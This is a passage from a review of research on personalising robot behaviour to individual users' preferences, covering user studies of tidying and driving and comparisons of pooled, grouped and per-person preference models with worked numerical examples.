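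In other benchmarks, the designers made up the differences between users. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, wrote 96 scenarios with different sorting rules, such as separating plastic from metal or winter clothes from summer ones. A language model using only common sense put 45.6% of new objects in the right place, compared with 91.2% when it first summarised some examples of the user's choices. Because the researchers invented the households, these percentages don't measure how often common sense would fail in real ones. The study's 40 human participants, who came from the researchers' own institutions, judged which of two layouts better matched a stated preference. They chose the layout closer to the benchmark's 82% of the time, so people can usually recognise someone else's rule, but the researchers didn't ask participants for their own rules. A newer benchmark, *Abstention-Aware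 Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026), includes deliberately unusual preferences, but its 30 users are also synthetic.

*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) gives a better measure of how much real people differ. In the study, 63 people dragged objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. The similarity score for two people's layouts was the number of placements they shared divided by the number of distinct placements in both together. The average score was 0.33 for the kitchen and 0.22 for the living room. Each room had ten objects, so 0.33 corresponds to two people agreeing on five of them (5 shared placements out of 15 distinct ones), and 0.22 to agreeing on three or four.

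That is a lot of disagreement, although the method exaggerates it somewhat. Each object could go in only one place, so a person equally happy with the side table and the coffee table appears to disagree with half the sample.

### From choices to reasons

To find out why the layouts differed, Fashae and colleagues also asked participants after each task to rate statements about four considerations: fitting things to the space, everyday convenience, keeping related things together, and putting things where other people would expect them. The researchers concluded that people prioritise these considerations differently.

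Their statistics suggest something closer to the opposite. They used a Friedman test, which checks whether the group as a whole ranks some considerations above others, and got a value of 154. For 63 people and four considerations, this converts to an agreement score of 154/(63 × 3), or 0.81, where 1 means that everyone ranked the four in the same order. Most people ranked space and convenience above the other two. Part of this agreement may come from the wording of the statements, since some are easier to agree with than others. Still, the participants seem to have differed much more in where they put things than in which considerations they thought important.

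Two people who both keep their most-used things within reach will arrange their kitchens differently if they use different things. A robot could use the same weights for both if it learned each person's routines.

The study also contains some evidence of different features. Between 21% and 32% of the written explanations mentioned something outside the four considerations, such as the look of the room, other people in it or the participant's own height. Some of these answers only complained about confusing labels, and the researchers count others, such as what a person can reach, as refinements of convenience. Appearance and social influences are harder to fit into the four considerations.

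Some features would be hard for a robot to discover by looking. *EgoAsk* (2026) reviews the information household robots need about particular users, including who owns an object, what it means to them and any special use they have for it. A robot that relies only on what people usually do with chipped mugs might throw away one that belonged to somebody's grandmother, because it looks like any other.

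Fashae and colleagues then gave a planning program the self-reported weights of four selected participants. The program put between 40% and 90% of the objects where the participant had put them. They did not try one participant's weights on another's room, so we can't tell how much of this agreement depended on using the participant's own weights.

*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) provides the clearest case of people using different features. The study recruited 75 people through social media. In two abstract scenes, they had to divide coloured shapes into two lines, either by shape or by colour. A neural network that summarised each person's layout in two numbers placed the colour sorters and the shape sorters in separate clusters. A person who sorts by colour does not need to consider shape in this task. However, the instructions offered only these two options, so the study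 does not show that people would split this way unprompted.

For a dining table, the clusters separated left-handed from right-handed people. Both groups may share the same features and weights. If everyone wants the knife near the hand that will hold it, the robot only has to learn which hand that is.

Eight further participants from the same group of 75 scored layouts from 0 to 10. The network used each participant's arrangement of one abstract scene to predict how they would arrange the other.

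| Layout for the new scene | Average score |
|---|---|
| Predicted for this person | 9.65 |
| Copied from a random other person | 5.88 |
| Average of everyone's positions | 2.17 |

The average layout did far worse than a stranger's layout. Averaging a row sorted by colour with a row sorted by shape produces a jumble that suits neither kind of person, much like the "average person" that Tucker and Messick warned about. A robot that has to guess would do better to copy one real person's layout than to average everyone's.

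Differences between people mattered less in realistic scenes. When the network reproduced each person's own dining table and office desk, its layouts scored about 9.0. A method that learned only which layouts were generally tidy scored 7.4, so most people shared a good part of what they wanted.

### Different commands for the same goal

People who want the same result may ask for it differently. In *ProVox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) showed 26 people a video of a robot arm putting lotion, a pen and candy into a bag. Participants had to get the robot to do the same with as few instructions as possible. They described the goal in their own words and could combine simple commands, such as picking up an object or opening the gripper, into new ones.

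Together, the participants taught 39 different behaviours under 33 names. Five people created a command called "pack", using at least three different sequences of steps among them. A robot that learned "pack" from one household member could do the wrong thing for another, even if both wanted the same bag with the same contents.

This is evidence about vocabulary and how people divide up a task, not about what they want, since everyone was assigned the same goal. Some of the differences may still reflect real concerns. Grannen and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who doesn't fully trust the robot and so separates reaching for an object from putting it in the bag, which lets the user check the first step before the robot continues. This user cares about having a chance to intervene, which a more trusting user may ignore.

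With a participant's own goal and commands, the robot's planner suggested an average of 9.0 helpful actions, compared with 0.4 when it had only a generic goal and the standard commands. But the generic goal, "to help the user with a tabletop task", didn't mention the bag, so another participant's description might have worked just as well as the person's own.

Nine other people, aged 25 to 28, packed lunch bags alongside a real robot. The personalised version, which also suggested what to do next, cut the average time from 19.0 to 11.6 minutes. Setting it up took another 5.6 minutes, so it saved little time overall for three lunch bags, although the setup time would matter less in a longer job. Here too the researchers told each person what to pack.

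### Judging what would suit someone else

Robots for older or disabled people are an obvious place to look for differences. In *Designing for Difference*, Livanec, Londoño and colleagues (2025) filmed 28 versions of a scene in which a robot and a person unpack groceries, combining seven robot behaviours with four partners: a young woman, a young man, a man on crutches and an older woman. A human in a full-body suit played the robot. Then 112 people in the United States each watched seven of the videos and answered questions about qualities such as fairness, usefulness and friendliness.

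Before the study, a team from computer science, robotics, anthropology and psychology predicted the ratings. For example, they expected that a robot putting out all the refrigerated food at once would overwhelm the older woman and the man on crutches, and that observers would prefer it to alternate between refrigerated and other items. The observers showed no such preference. Of the team's eight predictions about robot behaviour, the data confirmed one, partly supported three and did not support four.

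The confirmed prediction was unsurprising. Observers disliked a robot that unpacked everything else first and made its partner wait for the refrigerated food, rating it about 16 points below the other behaviours on a scale with a maximum of 66. The failed predictions might mean that experts are poor judges of what observers find suitable. Livanec and colleagues think the differences between the videos may have been too subtle to notice. They also point out that crutches were not much of a handicap in a task done mostly with the hands.

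Observers gave higher ratings when the robot handed items over (54.7) than when it put them on the table (48.0). The table average is lower partly because it includes the behaviour that made people wait, which had no handover version. Without that behaviour, the published averages imply a gap of about 3 points instead of 6.6.

The study varied the person on the screen, not the person giving the rating, so it shows what American observers think suits an older woman, which may differ from what older women want. The main analysis adds all the ratings into one score, so it can't show whether observers considered different features for different partners or weighted the same features differently.

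Culture is another likely source of differences. Wu and colleagues mention it as a reason people tidy differently, but did not measure it. Michiel Joosse and colleagues compared countries in *Cultural Differences in How an Engagement-Seeking Robot Should Approach a Group of People* (2014), an online survey in China, the United States and Argentina. Respondents generally wanted the robot to stay out of people's intimate space, but Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than Americans did. Argentinians answered more like the Americans.

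For a robot carrying a mug, this suggests a shared concern with personal space. The answers do not show whether the groups gave that concern different weights or measured "too close" differently. National averages are also weak evidence about a single household, where two people from the same country may differ more than the averages do.

### What people do, say and prefer

Teaching a robot by demonstration relies on the assumption that people want it to do the task roughly as they would. Chandrayee Basu and colleagues tested this assumption for driving in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017). Participants drove in a simulator and later rode in simulated autonomous cars with different driving styles. They tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was their own, although they drove more aggressively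 than they thought.

So a car that copied its owner's driving would be too aggressive, and owners asked whether they wanted the car to drive like them might well say yes and then dislike the result. Letting people experience several styles and choose between them was a better guide to their preferences than copying their driving or asking that question. The participants' preferences also depended on the driving situation, so a single setting from "defensive" to "aggressive" wouldn't capture them.

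In the study, choices differed between the driver and passenger roles, which could have several explanations. Passengers may give more weight to safety than drivers do, or they may notice things, such as the distance to the car ahead, that drivers stop noticing once they feel in control. Someone watching a robot carry a mug is in much the same position as a passenger.

Seeing a robot in person may also raise new concerns. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates and Beyond*, asked people what they would want to know before letting a robot do a task in their home. They analysed answers from 101 people who watched videos online and 14 who watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. Several people in the lobby asked how much space the robot would need, which nobody online had mentioned.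 One worried that a dropped can would damage a ceramic tile floor.

An assigned goal would have excluded these features. But the two groups contained different people, so we can't be sure that the real robot prompted the new concerns. Even the second group was imagining a robot at home. None of the studies described so far in this section involved observing a robot at work in a participant's own house, with its real floor, clutter and other residents.

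### Measuring the same person again

Disagreement between two people means little without knowing how often each would contradict their own earlier choices. In Fashae and colleagues' kitchen, two strangers agreed on about five objects out of ten. If people who came back a month later matched nine of their own earlier placements, most of the disagreement between strangers would reflect stable differences, but if they matched only five, there would be no sign of lasting personal preferences.

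The study came close to testing this, since everyone organised each room twice, once from scratch and once by changing an existing layout. But Fashae and colleagues don't report how similar each person's two layouts were, only how similar different people's layouts were.

Kapelyukh and Johns found some consistency, since the way a person sorted one abstract scene predicted how they sorted the other. But both scenes were part of a session of about five minutes, and people could easily apply the same rule twice. The layouts may also contain some noise, because participants gave the network's version of their own layouts an average score of 8.8 and the originals 8.5. With eight participants this small difference may be chance, but Kapelyukh and Johns suggest that the network had smoothed out careless placements.

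*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) collected more layouts from each person. Each of 72 online workers arranged six sets of objects in one setting, such as a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. For one fridge, the researchers compared five of these workers with two invented users who followed fixed rules. The workers' layouts varied more from one set of objects to the next.

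Some of that variation is probably noise, and some must come from the change of objects. But a person can also follow a consistent rule that the researcher hasn't measured. Ramachandruni and Chernova give the example of someone who puts peanut butter on different shelves but likes to keep it next to the bread. This person seems inconsistent if the robot records only shelves, but quite predictable if it records which foods are together. So how noisy people seem depends partly on whether the robot has the right features, and the same ambiguity arises when a demonstration seems clumsy.

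| Study | Whose answers | Difference shown | Same person measured again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant and colleagues | 372 online workers | Choices | No |
| Fashae and colleagues | 63 online participants | Choices, some features | Same rooms, different starting layouts |
| Kapelyukh and Johns | 75 people from social media | Features, from two options offered | Similar scenes, same session |
| Ramachandruni and Chernova | 72 online workers | Choices | Same setting, different objects |
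| Grannen and colleagues | 26 people with some robot experience | Names and steps for one goal | No |
| Livanec and colleagues | 112 online observers in the US | Ratings of behaviour towards others | Different videos |

Wearable robots allow a cleaner test, because a wearer can adjust the same setting repeatedly without seeing its value. In *The Role of User Preference in the Customized Control of Robotic Exoskeletons* (2022), Kimberly Ingraham and colleagues had 24 people without disabilities walk in powered ankle braces. Several times, each participant adjusted the strength and timing of the assistance by feel until they liked it.

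Each person's settings were fairly similar across attempts but varied much more between people. Random error could not easily produce that pattern, so at least for this task, people have individual preferences that they can reproduce. Everyone adjusted the same two quantities, so the study shows differences in preferred values, not in features.

Newcomers to the exoskeleton chose stronger assistance as the experiment went on, and people who already knew about exoskeletons chose stronger assistance than the newcomers did.

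## Simulated tests of one shared model, a few, or one per person

If wearers of a powered ankle brace prefer different settings, the company that sells it can train one controller on everyone's feedback, train a separate controller for each wearer, or sort wearers into a few groups and train one controller per group. A single controller has plenty of data to learn from but may not suit a minority of wearers, while a personal one has only the few answers that one person is willing to give. Researchers have compared these options mostly in simulation, where they know what every user wants and can calculate how well a controller serves each of them.

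### What pooling does to a minority

Standard preference learning fits the noisily rational model to people's choices between pairs of options and gives each option a single score, even when the choices come anonymously from people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what the scores then measure. With unlimited data, and every pair compared equally often, they rank the options by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

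Borda count of a = average, over the options b, of P(a random person chooses a over b)

Suppose ten people compare two paths for the mug. The short path is 0.8 metres and passes over somebody's lap, where the person feature is 0.3. The detour is 1.1 metres and avoids everyone. All ten give path length a weight of −2 per metre. Nine don't mind the mug passing over a lap, but the tenth was once scalded and gives the person feature a weight of −40.

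| | Short path, over the lap | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each of the nine | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| Score for the tenth person | −13.6 | −2.2 |
| Average score | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Share of comparisons won | 58% | 42% |

On average the detour is better. But the nine choose the short path 65% of the time, so the short path wins most comparisons, and a robot trained on the pooled answers carries coffee over people's laps. Changing the tenth person's weight to −80 would not change this result, because that person already picks the detour virtually every time and cannot express a stronger preference through these choices.

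Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which helps them slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money. However, the Borda count also has the advantage of limiting the influence of a few people with extreme tastes.

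Pooling doesn't harm the ranking if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, as random error might. In the mug example the distribution differs between options, because everyone agrees about the detour but the tenth person differs greatly from the others about the lap.

A pooled ranking can also depend on which other options people saw. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe two equally common types of user. One type scores option 1 at 6 and option 2 at 1, while the other scores them at 3 and 9. Option 2 has the higher average and narrowly wins the pooled ranking. If the designer adds a third option that both types score at 2, option 1 comes first, with a Borda count of 0.62 to 0.55. They also checked 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, using scores estimated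 for groups of respondents, and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the pooled ranking in 306 of them. For a robot, adding a few bad recordings to the set people compare could change which of the good recordings it imitates.

More anonymous data would not solve the problem. If the tenth person's weight were −10 instead of −40, the short path would be better on average, but its share of comparisons won would rise only from 58% to 59%. Ten identical people with a slight preference for the short path could also produce the 58% result. Both papers prove that, in general, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal which option has the highest average score.

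Keeping track of who gave each answer helps, and Shirali and colleagues show that even linking pairs of answers from the same person allows a partial correction. To learn how strongly the tenth person objects, the robot would also have to offer some much longer detours. Someone with a weight of −40 would accept up to six extra metres to keep the mug off the lap, and someone with −80 would accept up to twelve. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to answer as further evidence.

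Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of scores for each option. An option that most people like and a few detest gets a wide range, and a cautious system can rank options by the low end of their ranges. They tried this on language models, using a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, the ordinary pooled model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and the best cautious model did so 13% of the time. A robot could treat laps with the same caution, but this would give a few objectors something close to a veto.

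### Sorting users into a few groups

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue on practical grounds for a small number of models. US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons intended for medical use. A maker with 10,000 wearers could hardly do this for 10,000 learned controllers, but might manage it for five. Personal controllers might also need revalidating, because wearers' preferences change with practice.

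Their method, PREC (preference-based reward clustering), learns from short recordings of movement that each user labels good or bad. It has four steps:

1. **Learn a shared encoder.** A neural network turns the robot's state and action at each moment into 128 numbers, and learns to do so by predicting how the state will change next. This step uses everyone's recordings but none of their labels, so mistaken labels can't affect it.
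2. **Assign users.** Each of K groups has its own reward, a small network that scores the encoder's output. A user joins the group whose reward best explains their labels. If group 1's reward gives three of a user's labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and group 2's gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the products are 0.50 and 0.12. With no prior reason to favour either group, the user joins group 1.
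3. **Refit the rewards.** Each group's reward learns from its members' labels at full weight and from everyone else's at 5%. The program then returns to step 2, for eight rounds in total.
4. **Train one policy per group.** Each policy learns from the shared recordings, scored by that group's reward.

Kim and colleagues prove that alternating steps 2 and 3 never worsens a single overall measure of fit, so that measure converges. The resulting grouping may not be the best possible one.

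The 5% weight keeps a small group from overfitting a few labels, but it also pulls the group towards the majority. With 30 users who give equal numbers of labels, outsiders supply 41% of the total weight in a group of two and 59% in a group of one.

The test used 30 simulated users and four standard simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Each body had three features, scored from 0 to 1. For HalfCheetah and Ant, these were stable posture, a consistent direction and keeping to a target speed. For Hopper and Walker2d, they were stable posture, energy efficiency and a regular gait. Every user had three non-negative feature weights that added up to 1, and labelled a recording good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. Users labelled 50 recordings each for Hopper and Walker2d, and 100 each for HalfCheetah and Ant. In some runs, the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to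 imitate human error.

After training, the researchers measured each user's welfare as that user's own weighted score for the movements their assigned policy produced. They summarised these scores in three ways: the mean, the mean among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when welfare is unequal. None is very sensitive to one user's low welfare. For example, if 29 users score 0.8 and one scores 0.1, the three measures are 0.78, 0.72 and 0.75.

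| Task | Mean | Worst-off 30% | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Walker2d | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Ant | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

These are PREC's scores, averaged over versions with two, three and five groups. Kim and colleagues compared it with two single-model methods, one that pooled all the labels and one designed to tolerate inconsistent labels. They also compared it with three personal methods: a separate model for each user, a model with a learned code for each user's identity, and variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a personal code from each user's labels. With accurate labels, the three- and five-group versions of PREC did best on all three measures in all four tasks, and the pattern largely held with noisy labels. The paper shows these comparisons in charts but doesn't print the other methods'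 scores.

The shared encoder and the 5% weight both helped. In Walker2d, removing both cut the welfare of the worst-off 30% of users from 0.48 to 0.19, while removing only the 5% weight cut it to 0.36. In this test, then, the weight helped the worst-off users more than its pull towards the majority hurt them. But in Ant, the worst-off users got very little from any version of PREC.

A separate test used a silhouette score, which reaches 1 for perfectly separated groups, to measure how well the groups matched users' true weights. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative 0.62. With five, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27, even though two of the alternatives knew the true features. Those methods first estimated each person's preferences from 50 labels and then grouped the estimates, so errors in those estimates affected the grouping.

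### How many answers a personal model needs

The advantage of grouping depends on how many labels each person is willing to give. In Hopper, Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500. With 10 to 50, PREC generally did much better than separate models or the pooled one. Separate models improved steadily with more data, and at 500 labels they had the highest mean and geometric mean.

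With few labels, the pooled model was best or nearly best for the worst-off users, perhaps because it had learned little beyond what everybody wanted. Those users' welfare fell sharply as the number of labels rose from 100 to 500. More data can therefore hurt a minority if the people providing it disagree and the robot can learn only one answer.

Few people would give 500 labels, which might take two or three hours at the pace of the earlier study on features that depend on context. Someone who wears a brace every day could spread the labels over several weeks, though their preferences might change in the meantime.

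The regulatory argument does not rule out personal settings. A maker could perhaps validate a setting, such as the strength of assistance, once for its whole permitted range. This is plausible when people differ along a few known settings. It would be harder with policies that a network has learned, because two similar rewards can produce quite different movements.

### A common set of directions

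*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes P3L (preference-PCA pluralistic learning), a method that lets every user have a different mixture of shared preferences. An encoder turns each recorded movement into a list of numbers. For every comparison in the crowd's data, the program subtracts the rejected movement's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction and its reverse, since some people want more of what others want less of.

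A new user answers some comparisons, and each direction gets a weight according to how well it predicts the answers:

weight of direction i = gᵢ / (sum of g over all directions)

Here gᵢ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that direction i gave to the user's actual answers. Suppose "farther from the laptop" gives each answer a probability of 0.8, its reverse gives 0.2, and "farther from people" and its reverse both give 0.5. The four values add up to 2, so the weights are 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. The two directions about people cancel out, which leaves a net preference of 0.3 for distance from the laptop. The robot then trains a policy for that user.

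The simulated tasks were driving on a highway, reaching for targets, controlling a humanoid and handling objects in a kitchen. Each simulated user wanted just one of the objectives built into the task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. New users answered between 15 and 250 questions, depending on the task. Only one of the two versions of P3L was given information about which answers in the crowd's data came from the same person.

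| Method | Answers predicted, 2 kitchen jobs | Wanted job done | Answers predicted, 4 kitchen jobs | Wanted job done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 50% | 27% | 55% | 0% |
| VPL | 50% | 36% | 52% | 10% |
| P3L with identities | 100% | 83% | 78% | 66% |
| P3L, anonymous | 90% | 33% | 72% | 5% |

When given users' identities, P3L did far better than the alternatives in the kitchen task. The anonymous version predicted people's answers nearly as well but seldom did what they wanted. Its success also varied widely between users, which the averages don't show. With three possible jobs, it succeeded 70% of the time for the user who wanted the microwave open, 3% for the one who wanted the kettle moved, and never for the one who wanted the light on. The anonymous version did better in the reaching task, where it predicted 94% of answers and its policies earned 28.6 points, compared with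 55% and 16.7 points for the single model.

The proofs about anonymous data don't rule out this approach, because P3L uses the crowd's data only to find the directions and then relies on the new user's answers, rather than looking for the best option for the average person. But the crowd's preferences may have little effect on those directions. Reversing an answer only reverses the sign of a difference, and PCA measures how widely the differences spread. When people want conflicting things, that spread is much the same whichever signs the differences have. Kalra and colleagues also train the anonymous version's encoder without the answers. Its directions therefore mostly reflect how the recorded movements vary, whether or not anyone cares about that variation.

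When the encoder is given people's identities, it learns to place movements preferred by the same person close together and movements preferred by different people farther apart, so the preferences do shape the directions. This may explain much of the gap in the kitchen results. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses the related difficulty that pairwise answers can mix groups with different preferences in ways that can't be separated without more information.

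Kalra and colleagues also tested users whose objective no training user shared. In the reaching task, they trained P3L on three users and tested it on the fourth. It predicted 100% of the new user's answers with identities and 94% without, compared with 42% for VPL. This is encouraging, but the new user wanted the arm to reach another target in the same space. Some of the targets conflict directly, such as left and right, so the new user may have wanted something close to the reverse of a known direction. A user who cared about how noisily the arm moved would have been a harder test.

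### A concern outside the shared features

Both designs start with one representation for everyone, but PREC's groups and P3L's users differ in how they turn it into a reward. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the same idea outside robotics, with a shared basis and a set of weights for each person. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, this works if the shared set contains everything that either of them cares about. PREC is more flexible than a list of weights because each group's network can combine the 128 numbers in its own way, but it can't recover information that those numbers leave out.

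A wearer who works in a quiet library might care mostly about the noise of the brace's motors, which the controller doesn't record. If the noise is unrelated to what it does record, no group's reward explains this person's labels better than chance. PREC still assigns the wearer to whichever group fits slightly better, since it has no option for "none of these". The wearer gets a gait designed for other people, and further complaints can at most lead to another group's gait, which may be no quieter. If slower walking happens to be quieter, the labels look like a preference for slowness, and the wearer gets a quieter brace only by walking more slowly than they would like.

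P3L would respond differently. Cara, who wants the mug's handle towards her, might base every answer on the handle. If no direction represents it, and it is unrelated to the other differences between the movements, each direction and its reverse predict her answers equally badly. Their weights cancel, and every path gets a score of zero. In practice, with a limited number of answers, the weights would never cancel exactly. After asking Cara dozens of questions, the robot would follow whatever accidental preference was left over and behave almost arbitrarily.

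In both cases, the robot's best explanation of the person's answers is hardly better than guessing. Like the low β described earlier, this poor fit could prompt the robot to ask for a new feature, after repeating some questions to rule out carelessness.

### Scripted answers and real people

The simulations can't show how often real users would care about something outside the shared features. Kim and colleagues chose three features for each body, simulated users who cared about nothing else, and measured welfare with the same three features, so an unbearably noisy policy would not have scored any lower. They also invented the users' weights, so the results don't show whether real wearers fall into three groups, thirty or none. They did try several arrangements, including two clusters, three clusters and a random spread, which at least shows that the grouping doesn't depend on one convenient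 pattern.

Even the welfare measures depend on the simulation. Comparisons show how much better one person finds one option than another, but they provide no common zero for judging whether Ana is worse off than Ben. Shirali and colleagues show that this rules out basing the choice on the worst-off person or the geometric mean when comparisons are the only data. Good-or-bad labels provide a little more information, although one person's "good" may be another's "barely acceptable". Simulated users avoid this problem because the researcher has put all their scores on the same scale.

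Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared scripted labels with real ones in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They had 50 people judge each pair of recordings as a simulated body learned to stand, walk or run. They trained one policy on the majority's answers and another on answers computed from the task's official reward. In the first round, when the movements were mostly flailing, human answers led to better policies. The two kinds of policy then performed similarly until the last round of feedback, after which the human-trained ones fell behind. The human-trained policies scored 61% of the ideal for standing, 80% for walking and 53% for running, compared with 96%, 91% and 60% for those trained on computed answers.

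Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to choose between movements that are both nearly right. Some of the gap could also arise because people's idea of standing well differs from the official reward. Because everyone had the same goal and taking the majority's answer removed any disagreement, the study supports using scripted labels to develop methods, but not to estimate how users differ.

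Using scripted labels instead of human ones can also affect which method looks best. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), older methods did better with scripted teachers than with human ones on some easy locomotion tasks. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with scripted teachers.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) partly tested the case for groups using real ratings. It simulated comparisons from ratings in two studies, one of them about coffee, and measured the loss to the worst-served group on a scale where 1 is ideal. A method that accounted for groups scored 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 in the other study, while a pooled version scored 1.23 and 1.32. But the groups were fixed beforehand, so a robot that had to discover them might do worse.

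In *PrefCLM* (2024), ten people used a system in which language models evaluate a robot's behaviour and the user's comments refine those evaluations. The users were more satisfied with the personalised behaviour, but the study did not test whether sorting people into groups would have satisfied them equally well. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real users and physical robots to future work.

A direct test would need few people. Thirty wearers could each label 50 gaits, and PREC could sort the wearers into three groups. Each wearer would then try and rank four controllers without knowing which was which: their own group's, another group's, a pooled one and a personal one. If wearers couldn't tell their own group's controller from another group's, the extra controllers would not be worth validating. The researchers should also ask what was wrong with each wearer's favorite controller, because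 the ranking would not reveal a concern that none of the controllers addresses.

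## Arguments over whose representation a robot should match

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat and a robot that brings their morning coffee to the table. Ana's laptop sits on the direct route. As before, Ana gives the laptop feature a weight of −10 and Ben gives the person feature a weight of −10. Both also lose 2 points for every metre the robot travels. The robot has three possible paths.

| Path | Length (m) | Ana's score | Ben's score |
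|---|---|---|---|
| Over Ana's laptop | 0.8 | −4.6 | −1.6 |
| Over Ben's lap | 1.1 | −2.2 | −5.2 |
| Around both | 1.6 | −3.2 | −3.2 |

Ana and Ben each like best the path the other likes least. The robot already has complete information about what they want, so better elicitation won't determine which path it should take. Researchers have proposed several targets for the robot's representation: each user's own representation, one that the robot and user build together, one that resembles people's only where that helps, and the norms of the place where the robot works.

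### The person who judges the result

Bobu and colleagues want robots to match the user's representation because people are the final judges of what a robot does. If Ana judges a delivery by how far the coffee stayed from her laptop, a robot that ignores the laptop does badly by her standard, even if it does well by someone else's. This argument suits a narrow job like carrying coffee. Even Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024), who reject people's preferences as a general target for AI, accept learned rewards for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one concern against another.

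However, the user's representation may be incomplete, mistaken or unstable. Gaps and mistakes are easier to address than instability. For example, Ben may be happy for coffee to pass over the laptop only because he thinks it is an old one that nobody uses. As a partial remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe aiming for what a person would want if they were better informed. The robot can then correct Ben's belief about the laptop and still leave the judgment to him.

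It is harder to deal with representations that change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. Similarly, after ruining a keyboard, Ana might tell the robot never to carry coffee over her laptop, whatever she says later. A week later, when she is late for a meeting, she might tell it to take the short way. Both instructions are hers, and neither rests on a factual mistake. If people form a new representation of a task each time, as the maze experiments suggest, such conflicts may be common.

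Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant instead of any one set of the user's preferences. A good assistant remembers that it may not know what the user wants, does not assume that a preference from one setting holds in another, and helps the user make hard choices without making them for her. The robot could remind Ana of her rule and ask whether she wants to break it. That seems sensible and would take her a few seconds. But the robot would then be following a standard for how to treat Ana as well as matching her representation.

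It is still unclear whose representation a robot should match when people share a table. Suppose Ana wants coffee kept away from her laptop, Ben wants it kept away from his lap, and neither considers the other's concern. A robot that matches whoever gave the order will carry coffee over whatever the other person wanted to protect. A union representation, which includes what either person considers relevant, would let the robot account for both concerns, but it would still need a way to weigh them.

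### Building a representation together

The robot could also help improve the user's representation. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot and the person take turns teaching each other, since each may know only part of what the task requires. For example, the robot might sense from the weight on its wrist that a mug is full, which Ana can't see from her chair.

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes how such an exchange might work between people and generative AI. In its main example, someone asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old", meaning less text and bolder shapes, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. Each side has formed what the paper calls a conceptual frame, which covers the attributes that matter, their preferred values, how they depend on one another, any firm limits, and their relative priority. The frame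 also includes a broader idea of the task, such as a museum poster or a birthday invitation. The two frames can differ in any of these respects, so a request to make the poster "less childish" may change the wrong thing.

An alignment game is an exchange in which two sides find a difference between their frames and repair it. A participant can change the information under discussion ("ignore the footer"), prompt the other to think differently (by asking them to imagine a child seeing the poster from across a hallway), or edit the frame directly (by saying that readability matters more than novelty). The other side accepts, rejects or counters the move. The game ends when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task, so the two frames don't have to be identical.

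This could help with the two people who said "keep the mug away from the laptop", one meaning horizontal distance and the other straight-line distance. The robot could hold the mug 40 centimetres directly above the laptop and ask whether that is too close. The person who fears spills would say yes, and the person who fears a knock to the screen would say no.

There is little evidence so far that alignment games work. Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework through more than 200 hours of discussion and applied it to problems users had reported with three existing systems, for quiz writing, creative coding and essay writing. They did not test whether the framework's moves would have helped, and they acknowledge that the misunderstandings they inferred may not have caused the problems.

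*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, in which a language model draws a user's reasoning as an editable graph. In a travel plan, for example, group size might determine the type of accommodation, which affects the budget. The system asks at most one clarifying question per turn, and adds its own suggestions to the record of the user's reasoning only once the user confirms them. Twelve people used it for planning tasks, and it let them revise their reasoning more precisely than an ordinary chat did. But people explain travel plans in words, and they may never mention that they care about the tilt of a mug.

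Talking can clear up misunderstandings between Ana and Ben. If Ben learns that the laptop holds Ana's thesis, he may start to care about it too and stop preferring the path over it. If he learns this and still wants the fastest route, they understand the situation the same way but want different things, and discussing features further won't resolve their disagreement.

### When teaching changes what people want

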